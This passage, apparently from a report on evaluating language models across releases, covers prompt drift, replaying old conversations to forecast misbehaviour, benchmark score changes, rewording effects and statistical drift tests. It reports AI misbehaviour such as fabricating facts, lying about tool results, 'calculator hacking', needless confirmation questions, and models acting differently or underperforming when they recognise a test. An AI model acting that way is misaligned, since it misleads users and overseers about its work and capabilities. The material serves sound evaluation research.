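To estimate how much such access helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small model, varying only the share of training data that came from the Arena. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, while the copies with 30% and 70% Arena data won 42.7% and 49.9%. All three scored between 64% and 67% on MMLU, and neither copy trained on Arena data scored higher than the one without. An evaluator who saw only the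 Arena results would see a large improvement without learning that it did not extend to MMLU.

### New users, new habits and new products

The average prompt may change because the people using the system change. Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT's early adopters were disproportionately male, that this gap later narrowed dramatically, and that use grew faster in lower-income countries. A later paper with the same title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), compared India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Emotional and self-reflective conversations were among the five largest topic clusters in Brazil, at 5.5%, but outside the top 15 in the other three. Growth in Brazil would therefore change the overall mix even if no individual user asked for anything different.

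But new users explain only part of the shift toward non-work messages on ChatGPT. Chatterji and colleagues found that people who joined later sent a larger share of non-work messages, but the differences between cohorts were relatively small. For example, if newer users sent half of all messages in June 2025 and their non-work share were six points higher than everyone else's, their arrival would explain three points of the 20-point rise. Most of the rise would have to come from existing users who changed what they asked or how often they asked it.

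*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) offers more direct evidence because it follows the same participants over time. They raised a wider range of topics as time went on and turned to ChatGPT more often for sensitive ones such as health and mental health. The paper suggests that growing trust may be the reason, but newer models arrived over the same period, so it can't separate the effect of habit from that of better models.

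Comparing new and experienced users at a single point in time provides weaker evidence. In its March 2026 edition, Anthropic found that experienced users attempted higher-value tasks and got successful responses more often. They may have learned this through experience, or people who signed up early may have had different jobs and skills from the start. In the second case, today's new users may never resemble them.

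Reweighting an old archive of prompts can correct for an increase in the share of users who are in Brazil. It helps less if existing users have started asking about their health, because the archive may contain few health prompts, and those few may come from people with unusual needs.

Prompts can also disappear from a source because people move the same work to another product. Anthropic found that coding was shifting from Claude.ai to automated workflows that use its models through an API. An evaluator who sampled only Claude.ai chats would see fewer coding prompts, even if people were asking Claude for as much code as before.

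The new product can also change how many prompts a task takes. In the June 2026 data, the median chat conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth (a figure that includes Cowork, another Anthropic product). In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median session that produced the same kind of output had one human prompt. The requests were similar, so an archive of single chat turns could cover the right topics and still fail to represent how people now delegate the work.

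Anthropic also rated how much each task left to Claude's judgement, on a scale from 1 to 5, and found an average difference of 0.37 points between Claude Code and the other two products. About two thirds of that difference came from people delegating more on the same tasks. The other third came from a different mix of outputs, so matching the mix would remove only that part.

Usage may differ even more between different companies' products. Programming accounted for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, according to National Review's coverage of Chatterji and colleagues' paper, while coding made up 35% of use in Anthropic's February 2026 sample. The studies covered different periods and used different categories, so the gap is approximate, but prompts from one company's users would clearly be a poor substitute for prompts from the other's.

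### Replaying past conversations to forecast a new model

OpenAI has used real traffic to test whether old prompts can predict how a new model will behave after release, despite this drift. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader counted how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and later did the same for real conversations with the released model. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations across four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

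To forecast GPT-5.4's behavior, they replayed users' conversations with GPT-5.2. The table gives some of the results per 100,000 replies. "Confirmation hacking" means asking the user needless questions instead of doing the task. "Calculator hacking" means using the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it were searching.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
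|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate or invent tool results about three times as often as its predecessor. But it also predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, and it tripled instead. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases, so if the forecast was 10, the observed rate would typically be about 15 or 7.

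For GPT-5.4, assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue was nearly as accurate as replay. The published rates imply a median error of about 1.5 for both methods. Williams and colleagues had predicted that replay would be more accurate overall, but their test did not support this. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours.

Replay beat the baseline that always predicts no change on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on 3 of the other 9. The larger changes are the ones a developer most needs to know about. However, this split favours replay, because the baseline is bound to do badly on behaviours that changed. Nobody knows before release which behaviours will change this much, either.

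The representative sample had a clearer advantage over prompts that OpenAI had selected because they made earlier models misbehave. Over three releases, 13 of the rates that both methods covered changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replaying the representative sample correctly predicted the direction of the change for 12 of them, while the selected prompts did so for 7. Retesting old failures can show whether a developer has fixed them, but it gives little information about how often the new model will fail in ordinary use.

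Williams and colleagues registered a version of their GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release, then improved their simulation and revised the forecasts about six weeks later. The final forecasts were therefore not made entirely in advance, but they were revised before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes, which protects against fitting the forecasts to the results.

### How much of the error came from changed prompts

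Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own users. These prompts were current, so any gap between this replay and the real rates had to come from the simulation, such as a search tool that behaved differently from the live one. The gap between this replay and the one on GPT-5.2's conversations measured the effect of the changed prompts.

The simulation caused most of the largest errors, including the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging for most purposes, because drift in what users sent between these two releases did not make old conversations worthless, and engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what people will ask.

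The result may not hold for a bigger change. The GPT-5.2 conversations ended in January 2026 and the GPT-5.4 ones came from March, so users had little time to develop new habits. Williams and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence of robustness to a sudden change in what a model can do. They also left out business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files, where usage may have changed in other ways.

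A stored conversation also contains the old model's replies. If a user wrote "no, the other file" because GPT-5.2 had opened the wrong one, GPT-5.4 has to continue from a mistake it might not have made. Simulating several turns would replace the old model's replies with the new model's own, but in preliminary experiments this did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under the same model than between one model and the next. Changes to the product's hidden instructions may explain some of this variation. The researchers had sampled from a long period to get broad coverage, but concluded that the most recent traffic might have been better.

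### Forecasts from prompts two to three years old

Outside researchers can't replay private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the public dataset WildChat in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* WildChat contains conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 by people who received free access to ChatGPT models and agreed to share their chats. They had five recent OpenAI models write new final replies for about 100,000 of the conversations.

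For the three models in both studies, Williams and colleagues report that forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat prompts and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Forecasts from WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual errors could be much larger, with the range covering 95% of forecasts extending to about elevenfold. Prompts this old can distinguish common failures from rare ones, but they are a weak basis for judging whether one version is slightly safer than another.

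For six behaviours connected with agents, such as inventing tool results or claiming to work in the background, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as those for other behaviours. That is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 they give for a group of eight behaviours that includes these six, so the two figures probably measure error differently. Larger errors for these six are plausible in any case, because about two thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had no more than two user messages, and in 3% the user only said hello.

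## The same prompts on successive models: audits and case reports

Users' prompts change from one round to the next, but an evaluator can remove this source of error by giving every version the same prompts. The drift term in the decomposition is then zero, so any change in the average that exceeds chance is a relationship change. The model may have become better or worse at the task, or the scoring, the model's style of answering or its exposure to the test may have changed.

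### How far scores move between releases

Organisations often keep quoting a model's safety scores after its developer has released a new version under the same name. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined this practice using four lines of open chat models: Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. They gave three successive generations of each line, twelve models in all and none larger than 12 billion parameters, the same 200 questions from each of five tests. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs social bias, ToxiGen toxic text, and XSTest needless refusals. Each score is an average over three ways of presenting the questions.

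The average absolute change in score between adjacent generations was 8.00 points. Of the 40 changes, 19 (47.5%) were declines. To estimate how much scores would change by chance, Fan and colleagues pooled the success rates of each line's three generations and drew random scores from the pooled rates. The average change in this simulation was 2.22 points.

The simulation treats three presentations of the same 200 questions as independent evidence, so 2.22 may be too low. If the second and third presentations added no information, chance would produce a change of about 4 points, half of what the researchers observed. The observed changes are therefore larger than noise under either assumption. Reusing the same questions for every generation may instead make 2.22 too high, because it reduces chance differences.

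The four lines behaved quite differently, as the published scores show:

| Line | Average change, ignoring direction (points) | Downward changes | Largest change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 8.6 | 3 of 10 | +15.5 (BBQ) |
| Qwen | 11.3 | 7 of 10 | −26.6 (TruthfulQA) |
| Mistral | 3.7 | 4 of 10 | +6.5 (BBQ and ToxiGen) |
| Gemma | 8.3 | 5 of 10 | +34.7 (BBQ) |

The four largest changes make up a third of the total, and the median change is 5.7 points. Fan and colleagues report that truthfulness fell by an average of 3.1 points per generation, but Qwen 2.5 accounts for the whole decline. It scored 24.7% on TruthfulQA, down from 51.3% for Qwen 2. Without that pair, the average change is +0.3 points.

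Part of Qwen's fall may come from the scoring. The models could write at most 64 tokens, and one of the three presentations asked for reasoning and took the last option letter in the reply as the answer. A newer model that reasons for longer could hit that limit before giving its answer. But if the three presentations started with equal scores, a score of zero on that one would lower the average by only about 17 points, so this can't explain the whole fall.

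The audit has other limits. Only TruthfulQA is close to its standard form, and the labels for the ToxiGen and XSTest variants come from simple rules instead of fresh human judgements. Fan and colleagues used one set of 200 questions per test and did not measure how the results would vary with a different set. They kept only totals, not the outcome for each question, so nobody can calculate a paired standard error from their data. One "generation" of Yi is a larger model released at the same time as its predecessor.

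Fan and colleagues conclude only that a developer or buyer should test each materially new release again. Their data support this. An average error of 8 points is roughly what an evaluator would get by labelling 25 random prompts for the new version, so reusing an old score saves little work relative to the accuracy it loses.

### Gains and losses inside an average

The average score can also stay nearly the same across versions while results on many individual prompts change. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, looked for such changes in three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They used 500 graduate-level knowledge questions from SuperGPQA, 100 hard olympiad problems from Omni-MATH, and all 300 prompts in IFBench, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions. Each model answered every prompt 50 times.

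Xu and Wu counted a prompt as reliably better or worse if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant after correcting for the number of prompts. They checked this rule by shuffling the version labels on each prompt's 100 answers and repeating the classification 1,000 times. On every test, at least 95% of the shuffles produced no reliable changes.

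| Upgrade | Test | Change in average (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
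| | Omni-MATH | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

On all three tests, every upgrade reliably improved results on some prompts and reliably worsened them on others. A company that accepted GPT-5.5 because its IFBench average had risen would have lost reliability on one prompt in twelve. The shares of prompts that changed are probably higher than they would be on ordinary workloads, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models' scores still had room to change.

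Some changes were reversed in the next version. On Omni-MATH, 23 problems changed reliably from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and 24 from GPT-5.5 to Sol, but only 15 differed between GPT-5.4 and Sol. GPT-5.4's results on this test were therefore closer to Sol's than GPT-5.5's were. With only 100 problems, this may be chance, and GPT-5.5 was closer to Sol on the other two tests. Still, an evaluator with archived results from several versions can check which version's results correlate best with the new scores instead of assuming that the latest version's do.

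Old scores can still make the estimate of a new model's average more precise, even when results on a fifth of the prompts have reliably changed. Xu and Wu also drew one answer at random for each prompt and model, as an ordinary evaluation would. The agreement between those single answers implies a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.8 between versions, depending on the test and the upgrade. When an evaluator reruns a small random part of a large archive, using the old scores cuts the standard error by 40% if the correlation is 0.8 and by 13% if it is 0.5.

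Single answers are much less useful for identifying the prompts on which performance changed. Across the nine comparisons, 175 prompts went from a right answer to a wrong one, but only 87 of them were reliably worse over 50 attempts. Of the 457 reliable changes, the single answers showed 207 in the right direction, 18 in the wrong direction and 232 not at all. A developer who investigates every new failure on an old test set would spend about half the effort on prompts that were not reliably worse.

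Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, found a similar mixture of gains and losses in small open models. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 on 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro. By Cacioli's count, it did reliably better on 15.3% of the questions and reliably worse on 12.7%. The results for a second pair, Llama 3 and 3.1, are harder to use because the paper gives both 426 and 591 as the number of questions on which performance changed.

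Even the Qwen shares are probably too high. Each model answered every question ten times, and a change of two answers out of ten was enough to count as reliable. If both versions get a question right half the time, chance alone will produce a change that large in about half of cases. Cacioli's permutation test doesn't correct for this. Its threshold of 299 for Qwen is what we would get by giving each of the 560 changes a random direction, so it appears to test whether gains outnumber losses, not whether the changes exceed noise. About 24% of the questions changed by at least four answers in ten, so most of the finding holds under a stricter threshold.

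An organisation that reruns only the prompts its old version failed will tend to see improvement, whether or not the new version is better overall. In Cacioli's data, success rates rose reliably on some of the questions that Llama 3 almost always got wrong and fell on none of them, while the reverse happened on questions it almost always got right. This is partly unavoidable, since a success rate near zero can hardly fall.

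### The prime-number test

A well-known early case involved a change in the model's default answer. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. They first used only primes, and the June version got nearly all of them wrong. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that testing only primes can't show whether a model has lost an ability or switched its default answer from yes to no.

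In the revised version, Chen and colleagues used 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, close to chance. The June version called 98.7% of the numbers composite (the paper prints 99.7%, but the two figures it adds, 49.9% and 48.8%, total 98.7%). It therefore got about 99.8% of the composites right and 2.4% of the primes, so its accuracy on a test set would depend almost entirely on the proportion of primes in it.

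The revised figures partly support the objection. The June version was worse on a balanced set, so using only primes doesn't fully explain the fall. But most of the fall came from a change in how the model answered. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, which the March version wrote out and the June version skipped. The average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. When Chen and colleagues asked for an answer without reasoning, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. That difference accounts for 8.6 points of the 32.9-point fall, and the other 24.3 come from the lost benefit of reasoning.

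Another task in the same paper makes this clearer. The models had to count the "happy numbers" in a short interval, which takes only simple arithmetic on each number's digits. With a prompt that asked for reasoning, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. The request for reasoning had added 56.6 points in March and 3.2 in June, so accuracy without it rose slightly, from 27.0% to 32.0%. Users who kept the same prompt still got far more wrong answers in June, and an evaluation of how the product performs should count them. But an evaluator should try another prompt before concluding that the model has lost an ability.

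Chen and colleagues also describe a change in accuracy that came from whether the model answered before or after reasoning. In March, GPT-3.5 tended to write "No" first and then reason to the opposite conclusion. The scoring counted the first answer, so it marked these replies wrong even when the conclusion was right. By June, the model reasoned first, and its accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

Formatting still affects comparisons of much newer models. IFBench has an official strict score and a loose one that ignores certain surface formatting. Xu and Wu found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 on the strict score, but the difference on the loose score was 0.04 points. Compared with GPT-5.4, Sol scored 2.0 points lower on the strict score and about 0.7 points higher on the loose one. The strict score matters to a company whose software has to parse the replies, but a person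 reading them would hardly notice a difference.

### Why identical prompts get different scores

Results on the same prompts can also change because a model has really improved, though the improvement can be very uneven. In Cacioli's data, Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics, while Qwen 3 improved in physics and got worse in law. The correlation between the two model families' changes on individual questions was 0.11, so an evaluator who knew which prompts one developer's update had affected could have inferred almost nothing about which prompts the other's had affected.

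A second cause is training on leaked prompts. Suppose a model solves 80% of a test's problems, and a tenth of the problems then enter its training data. If the new version has memorised those and is otherwise unchanged, it will score 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 100, or 82%. This looks the same as a real two-point improvement. Pairing the versions by prompt doesn't help, because the leak affects only the new version. A larger test set makes the false gain statistically significant.

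In an experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, training on Chatbot Arena data more than doubled a small model's win rate on Arena prompts, which gives some idea of how large the effect can be. The training data came from the same source as the test but did not consist of leaked test questions, so the gain shows the effect of familiarity with the source. Memorising the actual questions could help more. However, leakage should raise scores, and Fan and colleagues point out that the many downward changes they found don't fit the simple explanation that later models have seen more of the test.

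The same improvement adds fewer percentage points when scores are already near the ceiling. Suppose a new version doubles the odds of success on every prompt. A group of prompts with a 50% success rate rises to 67%, but a group at 95% rises only to 97.4%. An evaluator who extrapolates from the larger gain will overestimate the gain on the easy prompts, and one who looks only at the easy prompts may wrongly conclude that progress has nearly stopped.

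Before choosing their tests, Xu and Wu measured how many questions could still show a change in current models. They took 30 questions from each of eleven candidate tests and ran each question ten times on all three GPT models. They counted a question as informative if at least one model got it right between 10% and 90% of the time. Only 2 of the 30 MMLU-Pro questions were informative, compared with 8 of the 30 from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 21 of the 30 hard Omni-MATH problems.

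If 2 in 30 is representative, a version that improved by 30 points on every informative MMLU-Pro question would gain only 2 points overall. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 22%. The condition also excludes the most informative questions, those that one version always fails and the next always passes. It doesn't separate questions that are too easy from those that are too hard, either. Even so, the result contrasts clearly with Cacioli's small models, which scored between 37% and 48% on MMLU-Pro and changed on many questions.

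*Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) had already used item response theory and found that the tests it examined had a low ceiling. Their hardest questions rarely had a difficulty above 1.0, while leading models such as DeepSeek-V3 had estimated abilities well above 3.0. Under the Rasch model, an ability two points above a question's difficulty gives an 88% chance of a correct answer, even on the hardest question.

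Finally, a model may behave differently because it recognises a test. Suppose a version misbehaves in 10% of ordinary conversations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a fifth of the test prompts, the measured rate is 8%. If its successor recognises three fifths of them and is otherwise identical, the measured rate is 4%. The evaluator would report that misbehaviour had halved, although users would see no difference. Freezing the prompts doesn't prevent this, because the model's ability to recognise them can still change. In capability tests, the error can go the other way if a model deliberately does worse when it detects a test.

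These causes can combine. A prompt set that has been in use for years may have leaked, scores on it may be near the maximum, and later models may recognise it. In that case, a rising average gives very little information about how the model would perform on new prompts.

### What rewording does to a score

An evaluator might try to get around leakage by rewording the old prompts. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) measured how much rewording alone changes scores. Its system, BenchDrift, uses one language model to rewrite a problem, a second to check that the right answer hasn't changed, and a third to mark the replies. The study applied it to eight open models and 500 problems each from GSM8K (school arithmetic), MMLU and MATH-Hard.

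A model's best score counts a problem as solved if the model solves at least one wording of it, while its worst score requires the model to solve every wording. The two scores differed by 74.7 points on average. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original GSM8K problems, with a best score of 99.2% and a worst score of 38.2%.

This range is less alarming than it sounds, because each problem had about 20 rewordings. If every rewording independently had a 10% chance of breaking a correct answer, only about 12% of correct answers would survive all 20. The effect of a single rewording is more relevant to a repeated evaluation. Changing the spacing of the text did the least harm, breaking 11.7% of correct answers, while splitting the problem into a series of smaller questions did the most, breaking 48.9%.

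Rewording also corrected some wrong answers, but too few to offset a strong model's losses. For example, writing problems in symbols made 25.3% of correct answers wrong and corrected 20.1% of wrong ones. At those rates, a score of 80% would fall to about 64%. Thakur and colleagues report that stronger models lose much more from rewording than they gain, while weak ones often gain. This is partly because a model that already gets 95% right can gain at most 5 points.

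Some of the rewordings may have changed the problem. No human checked them, and when Thakur and colleagues used other AI models to write, check and mark them, the share of problems that a model solved in the original wording but failed in at least one rewording fell from 45.9% to as little as 34.0%. One of the paper's examples looks doubtful. The original problem gives measurements for a row of books and asks for their total thickness. The printed part of the rewording asks several questions about the books but contains no measurements. Phi-4 replied that it had insufficient information, which was correct if the full text also omitted the measurements.

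Largely the same kinds of rewording were harmful across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models, so the effect isn't just noise. An evaluator who runs the original wording on the old version and a new wording on its successor could easily mistake the effect of the wording for a change in the model. Running both versions on the new wording avoids this.

### Correcting flawed questions

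Sometimes the questions or answer keys are wrong, and the evaluator has to change them. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) describes a statistical method that flags suspicious questions for experts to review. Across nine widely used tests, up to 84% of the flagged questions were problematic.

Wrong answer keys lower strong models' scores the most, because strong models more often give the right answer and lose the point. Suppose an old version can solve 80% of a test's problems and a new version 90%, but 6% of the keys are wrong. If neither version's answers ever match a wrong key, the measured scores are 75.2% and 84.6%. The measured gain is then 9.4 points instead of 10, and no model can score above 94% by solving problems correctly.

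Correcting the keys creates a worse problem if the evaluator applies the correction only to the new round. The new version's 90% would then be compared with the old version's recorded 75.2%, and a real gain of 10 points would look like 14.8. An evaluator who kept the old outputs can re-mark them with the corrected keys with little effort, but one who kept only the scores would have to rerun the old version. Xu and Wu released all 135,000 of their responses partly so that others could rescore them without querying models that may have changed or disappeared.

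If an evaluator corrects a flawed prompt, both model versions have to answer the corrected one, since regrading the old answers would miss any change caused by the clearer wording. The evaluator can instead drop the flawed prompt from both rounds, which keeps the comparison fair but narrows what the average covers.

### Frozen or refreshed questions

Evaluators have good reason to replace old questions when those questions have leaked into training data or when models already score near the maximum. LiveBench, for example, regularly adds new questions that developers have had little chance to train on. A refreshed set can also become harder as models improve and reflect what users now ask, but its scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) describes this problem with the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose second version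 introduced harder questions. Estimates of general ability from the two versions are on separate scales.

A new selection of questions can also change which of two closely matched models scores higher, even if difficulty and topic stay the same. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) kept half of the questions in each of five established tests, choosing those that favoured no model family, such as Llama or Qwen, after accounting for each model's general ability. They weighted the chosen questions to match the full test's mix of topics and difficulty.

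The overall rankings hardly changed, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of comparisons between families reversed. But among models within one point of each other, 31% to 47% of pairs reversed, depending on the test. With random halves that had the same mix of topics and difficulty, 11% to 35% of these close pairs reversed. Choosing neutral questions caused many more reversals than choosing at random on four of the five tests, but made no clear difference on the fifth, WinoGrande.

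Every question in each half was also in the full test, so two sets with no questions in common would probably give different results more often. When a question refresh coincides with a new model release, the new questions alone could therefore create or erase a lead of less than a point over another company's model.

Keeping some questions, called anchor questions, in both sets can restore part of the comparison. Evaluators use item response theory to estimate the anchors' difficulty in the first period and hold it constant in the second. They then use the new models' answers to the anchors to estimate those models' abilities on the old scale, and the models' answers to the new questions to estimate the difficulty of those questions on the same scale. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* suggests using the Big Bench tasks in both versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard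 as anchors.

*Growing Pains* applies this idea to growing collections of tests. In experiments on more than 400 models, 100 anchor questions per dataset predicted the full score to within 2 to 3 points and largely preserved the models' ranking. That is accurate enough to rank a model among hundreds of others but not to judge every upgrade, since four of the nine changes that Xu and Wu measured were smaller than 3 points.

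Anchors have also been exposed the longest, so they are the most likely to leak. If a new model has memorised some of them, the method will overestimate its ability and, as a result, the difficulty of the new questions. Evaluators therefore have to test whether the difficulty of the anchors has shifted.

The more reliable solution is to run the old version on the new questions as well. This requires one additional run and gives a paired comparison on questions that neither version has seen. But vendors retire their models, so an organisation that depends on a commercial service has to make the comparison while both versions are available. Errors also accumulate over several refreshes. If each link between adjacent versions has an independent error of 2 points, a comparison across four links has an error of 4. A small frozen set that every version answers avoids this accumulation until the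 set leaks or the models reach its maximum score.

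## How to check whether a past relationship still holds

Before relying on old data, an evaluator can test many of the assumptions behind it. Some tests need only the text of the prompts, while others need new expert labels or old outputs that the organisation has kept. It makes sense to run the text-only tests first, since a large drift in the prompts may rule out the old data before anyone pays for a label. The other tests are still needed when the text-only results are good, because the relationship can change while the prompts stay the same.

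### Comparing old and new prompts

The standardised mean difference is the gap between a feature's current and past averages, divided by its standard deviation. If old prompts averaged 120 words with a standard deviation of 80, and new ones average 132, the standardised difference is 12/80, or 0.15. Dividing by the standard deviation puts length, language and topic on the same scale. Unlike a test statistic, the result doesn't grow just because the samples are large.

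An ordinary test of two means is much too weak to show whether the old data is safe to use, though many evaluators would use the data if such a test found no significant difference. When an evaluator anchors 300 fresh prompts to the average of 800 old ones, a shift of only 0.046 standard deviations cancels the gain from using the old data, while the observed difference has a standard error of 0.068. A two-sided test at the 5% level would detect that shift about 10% of the time, compared with a false alarm rate of 5% if nothing had changed.

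A larger archive hardly helps. With $n$ current and $N$ historical prompts, the break-even shift divided by the standard error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{1/n-1/N}}{\sqrt{1/n+1/N}}=\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N+n}},$$

which is always below 1. The chance of detecting a break-even shift therefore never exceeds about 17%, however large $N$ is. With 300 and 800 prompts, the shift would have to reach 0.19 standard deviations, about four times the break-even size, for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

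In equivalence testing, the evaluator chooses the largest tolerable shift, say 0.05 standard deviations, and assumes that the true shift is at least that large unless the data show otherwise. The evaluator calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and accepts the prompts as equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05. If the true shift is 0.05 or more, this rule wrongly accepts the prompts at most 5% of the time. A small sample usually gives a wide interval, which makes the old data harder to accept, whereas in an ordinary significance test a small sample makes a real shift easier to miss.

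However, the test needs many prompts. For it to pass 80% of the time when nothing has shifted, the standard error must be no more than 0.0171. That takes about 3,400 current prompts if the archive is so large that its average is practically exact, or about 6,850 prompts in each sample if the two are the same size. With an archive of 800 prompts, the test could never pass, because the uncertainty in the archive's average alone makes the interval too wide. But none of these prompts needs a label, so the evaluator only has to collect them and measure their features.

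With 3,400 current prompts, an evaluator can anchor the 300 labelled ones to the current average and has little use for the old average. The equivalence test is more helpful for deciding whether results on archived prompts will represent current use.

Averages can also miss changes in combinations of features. Long prompts and coding prompts may each keep the same share of traffic while long coding prompts become twice as common. To detect such changes, the evaluator can mix equal numbers of old and new prompts, train a classifier on half of them to predict which round each came from, and test it on the other half. If the two rounds have the same distribution, the classifier's accuracy should be close to 50%.

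For a small shift in one known feature, though, a classifier is less sensitive than a comparison of means. If a normally distributed feature shifts by 0.05 standard deviations, the best possible classifier is right only 51% of the time, and the evaluator would need about 15,500 held-out prompts for an 80% chance of distinguishing that accuracy from guessing. For a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, the best accuracy is 54%, and about 980 held-out prompts are enough.

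A classifier can also tell the two sets apart for trivial reasons, such as new prompts mentioning a more recent year. The evaluator therefore has to check how the sets differ and whether the difference affects the outcome. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found significant shifts over time, between user groups and between regions, but its numerical measures did not show how the sets differed. The paper therefore paired the most typical prompts from one set with the prompts from the other that least resembled the first set. One prompt typical of high-volume users asked for a reply that was "VERY SHORT, CONCISE & CLEAR". Such pairs are easy to overinterpret, since any collection contains odd prompts. Comparing the new outliers with equally unusual old prompts would be fairer.

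### Labelling a small current sample

To detect a relationship change, the evaluator has to run the new version on a random sample of current prompts and have an expert label the outputs. Comparing prompt features cannot reveal it. In the prime-number test, GPT-4's accuracy fell sharply, yet every standardised difference would have been zero and a classifier could not have told the two sets of prompts apart better than chance.

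The evaluator can then compare the slope of the outcome on a feature in the two rounds. Suppose outputs receive a score from 0 to 1. In the old round, the score rose by 0.20 for each standard deviation of a feature such as how specific the request was, with a standard error of 0.01. In the new sample, the slope is 0.12, with a standard error of 0.035. The test statistic is

$$z=\frac{0.20-0.12}{\sqrt{0.01^2+0.035^2}}\approx 2.2.$$

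Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time, so the old slope probably no longer holds.

If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, these standard errors correspond to about 1,200 old labels and 120 new ones. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the new sample, so adding old labels would not make the test much more sensitive. With these samples, the test would detect a change of 0.10, half the old slope, about 80% of the time. Detecting a change of 0.05 as often would take more than 600 new labels.

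Predictions from the old round can also become wrong while the slope stays the same. For example, if the new version scores 0.10 higher on every prompt, each prediction is 0.10 too low. The evaluator should also calculate the residuals (actual scores minus the scores predicted from the old round) and test whether they average zero. With 120 labels, this average has a standard error of about 0.035.

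The average residual also reflects features that nobody recorded. If users have moved from summaries to code and the organisation records only length, the feature comparison will show no change, but the old predictions will be wrong on the labelled sample. The residuals won't identify the cause, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so the average is worth calculating separately for each main kind of prompt.

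The number of labels this check needs depends on the size of the change. In the audit by Fan and colleagues, the average change between generations was 8 points, and it stayed between 6.4 and 9.4 points when the researchers left out individual tests or model lines, or scored the answers more strictly. If the success rate is about 80% and the old average is known precisely, an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point change requires about 200 current labels, while the same chance of detecting a 2-point change requires about 3,100. With 3,100 new labels, their plain average has a standard error of only 0.7 points, so the old data add little.

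An evaluator who takes only a feature average from past data can skip the slope and residual tests, because this method doesn't use the old outcomes.

HERO's first step instead requires each labeler's error rates to hold, so the evaluator has to compare the labelers with the expert on new outputs. That takes many expert labels. If 20% of outputs are defective, 120 expert labels contain about 24 defects. A labeler who judged all 24 and caught half would have an estimated sensitivity of 50%, with a standard error of about 10 points. The evaluator could easily miss a fall from 50% to 40%, which is enough to distort the estimated defect rate.

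### Finding prompts that became easier or harder

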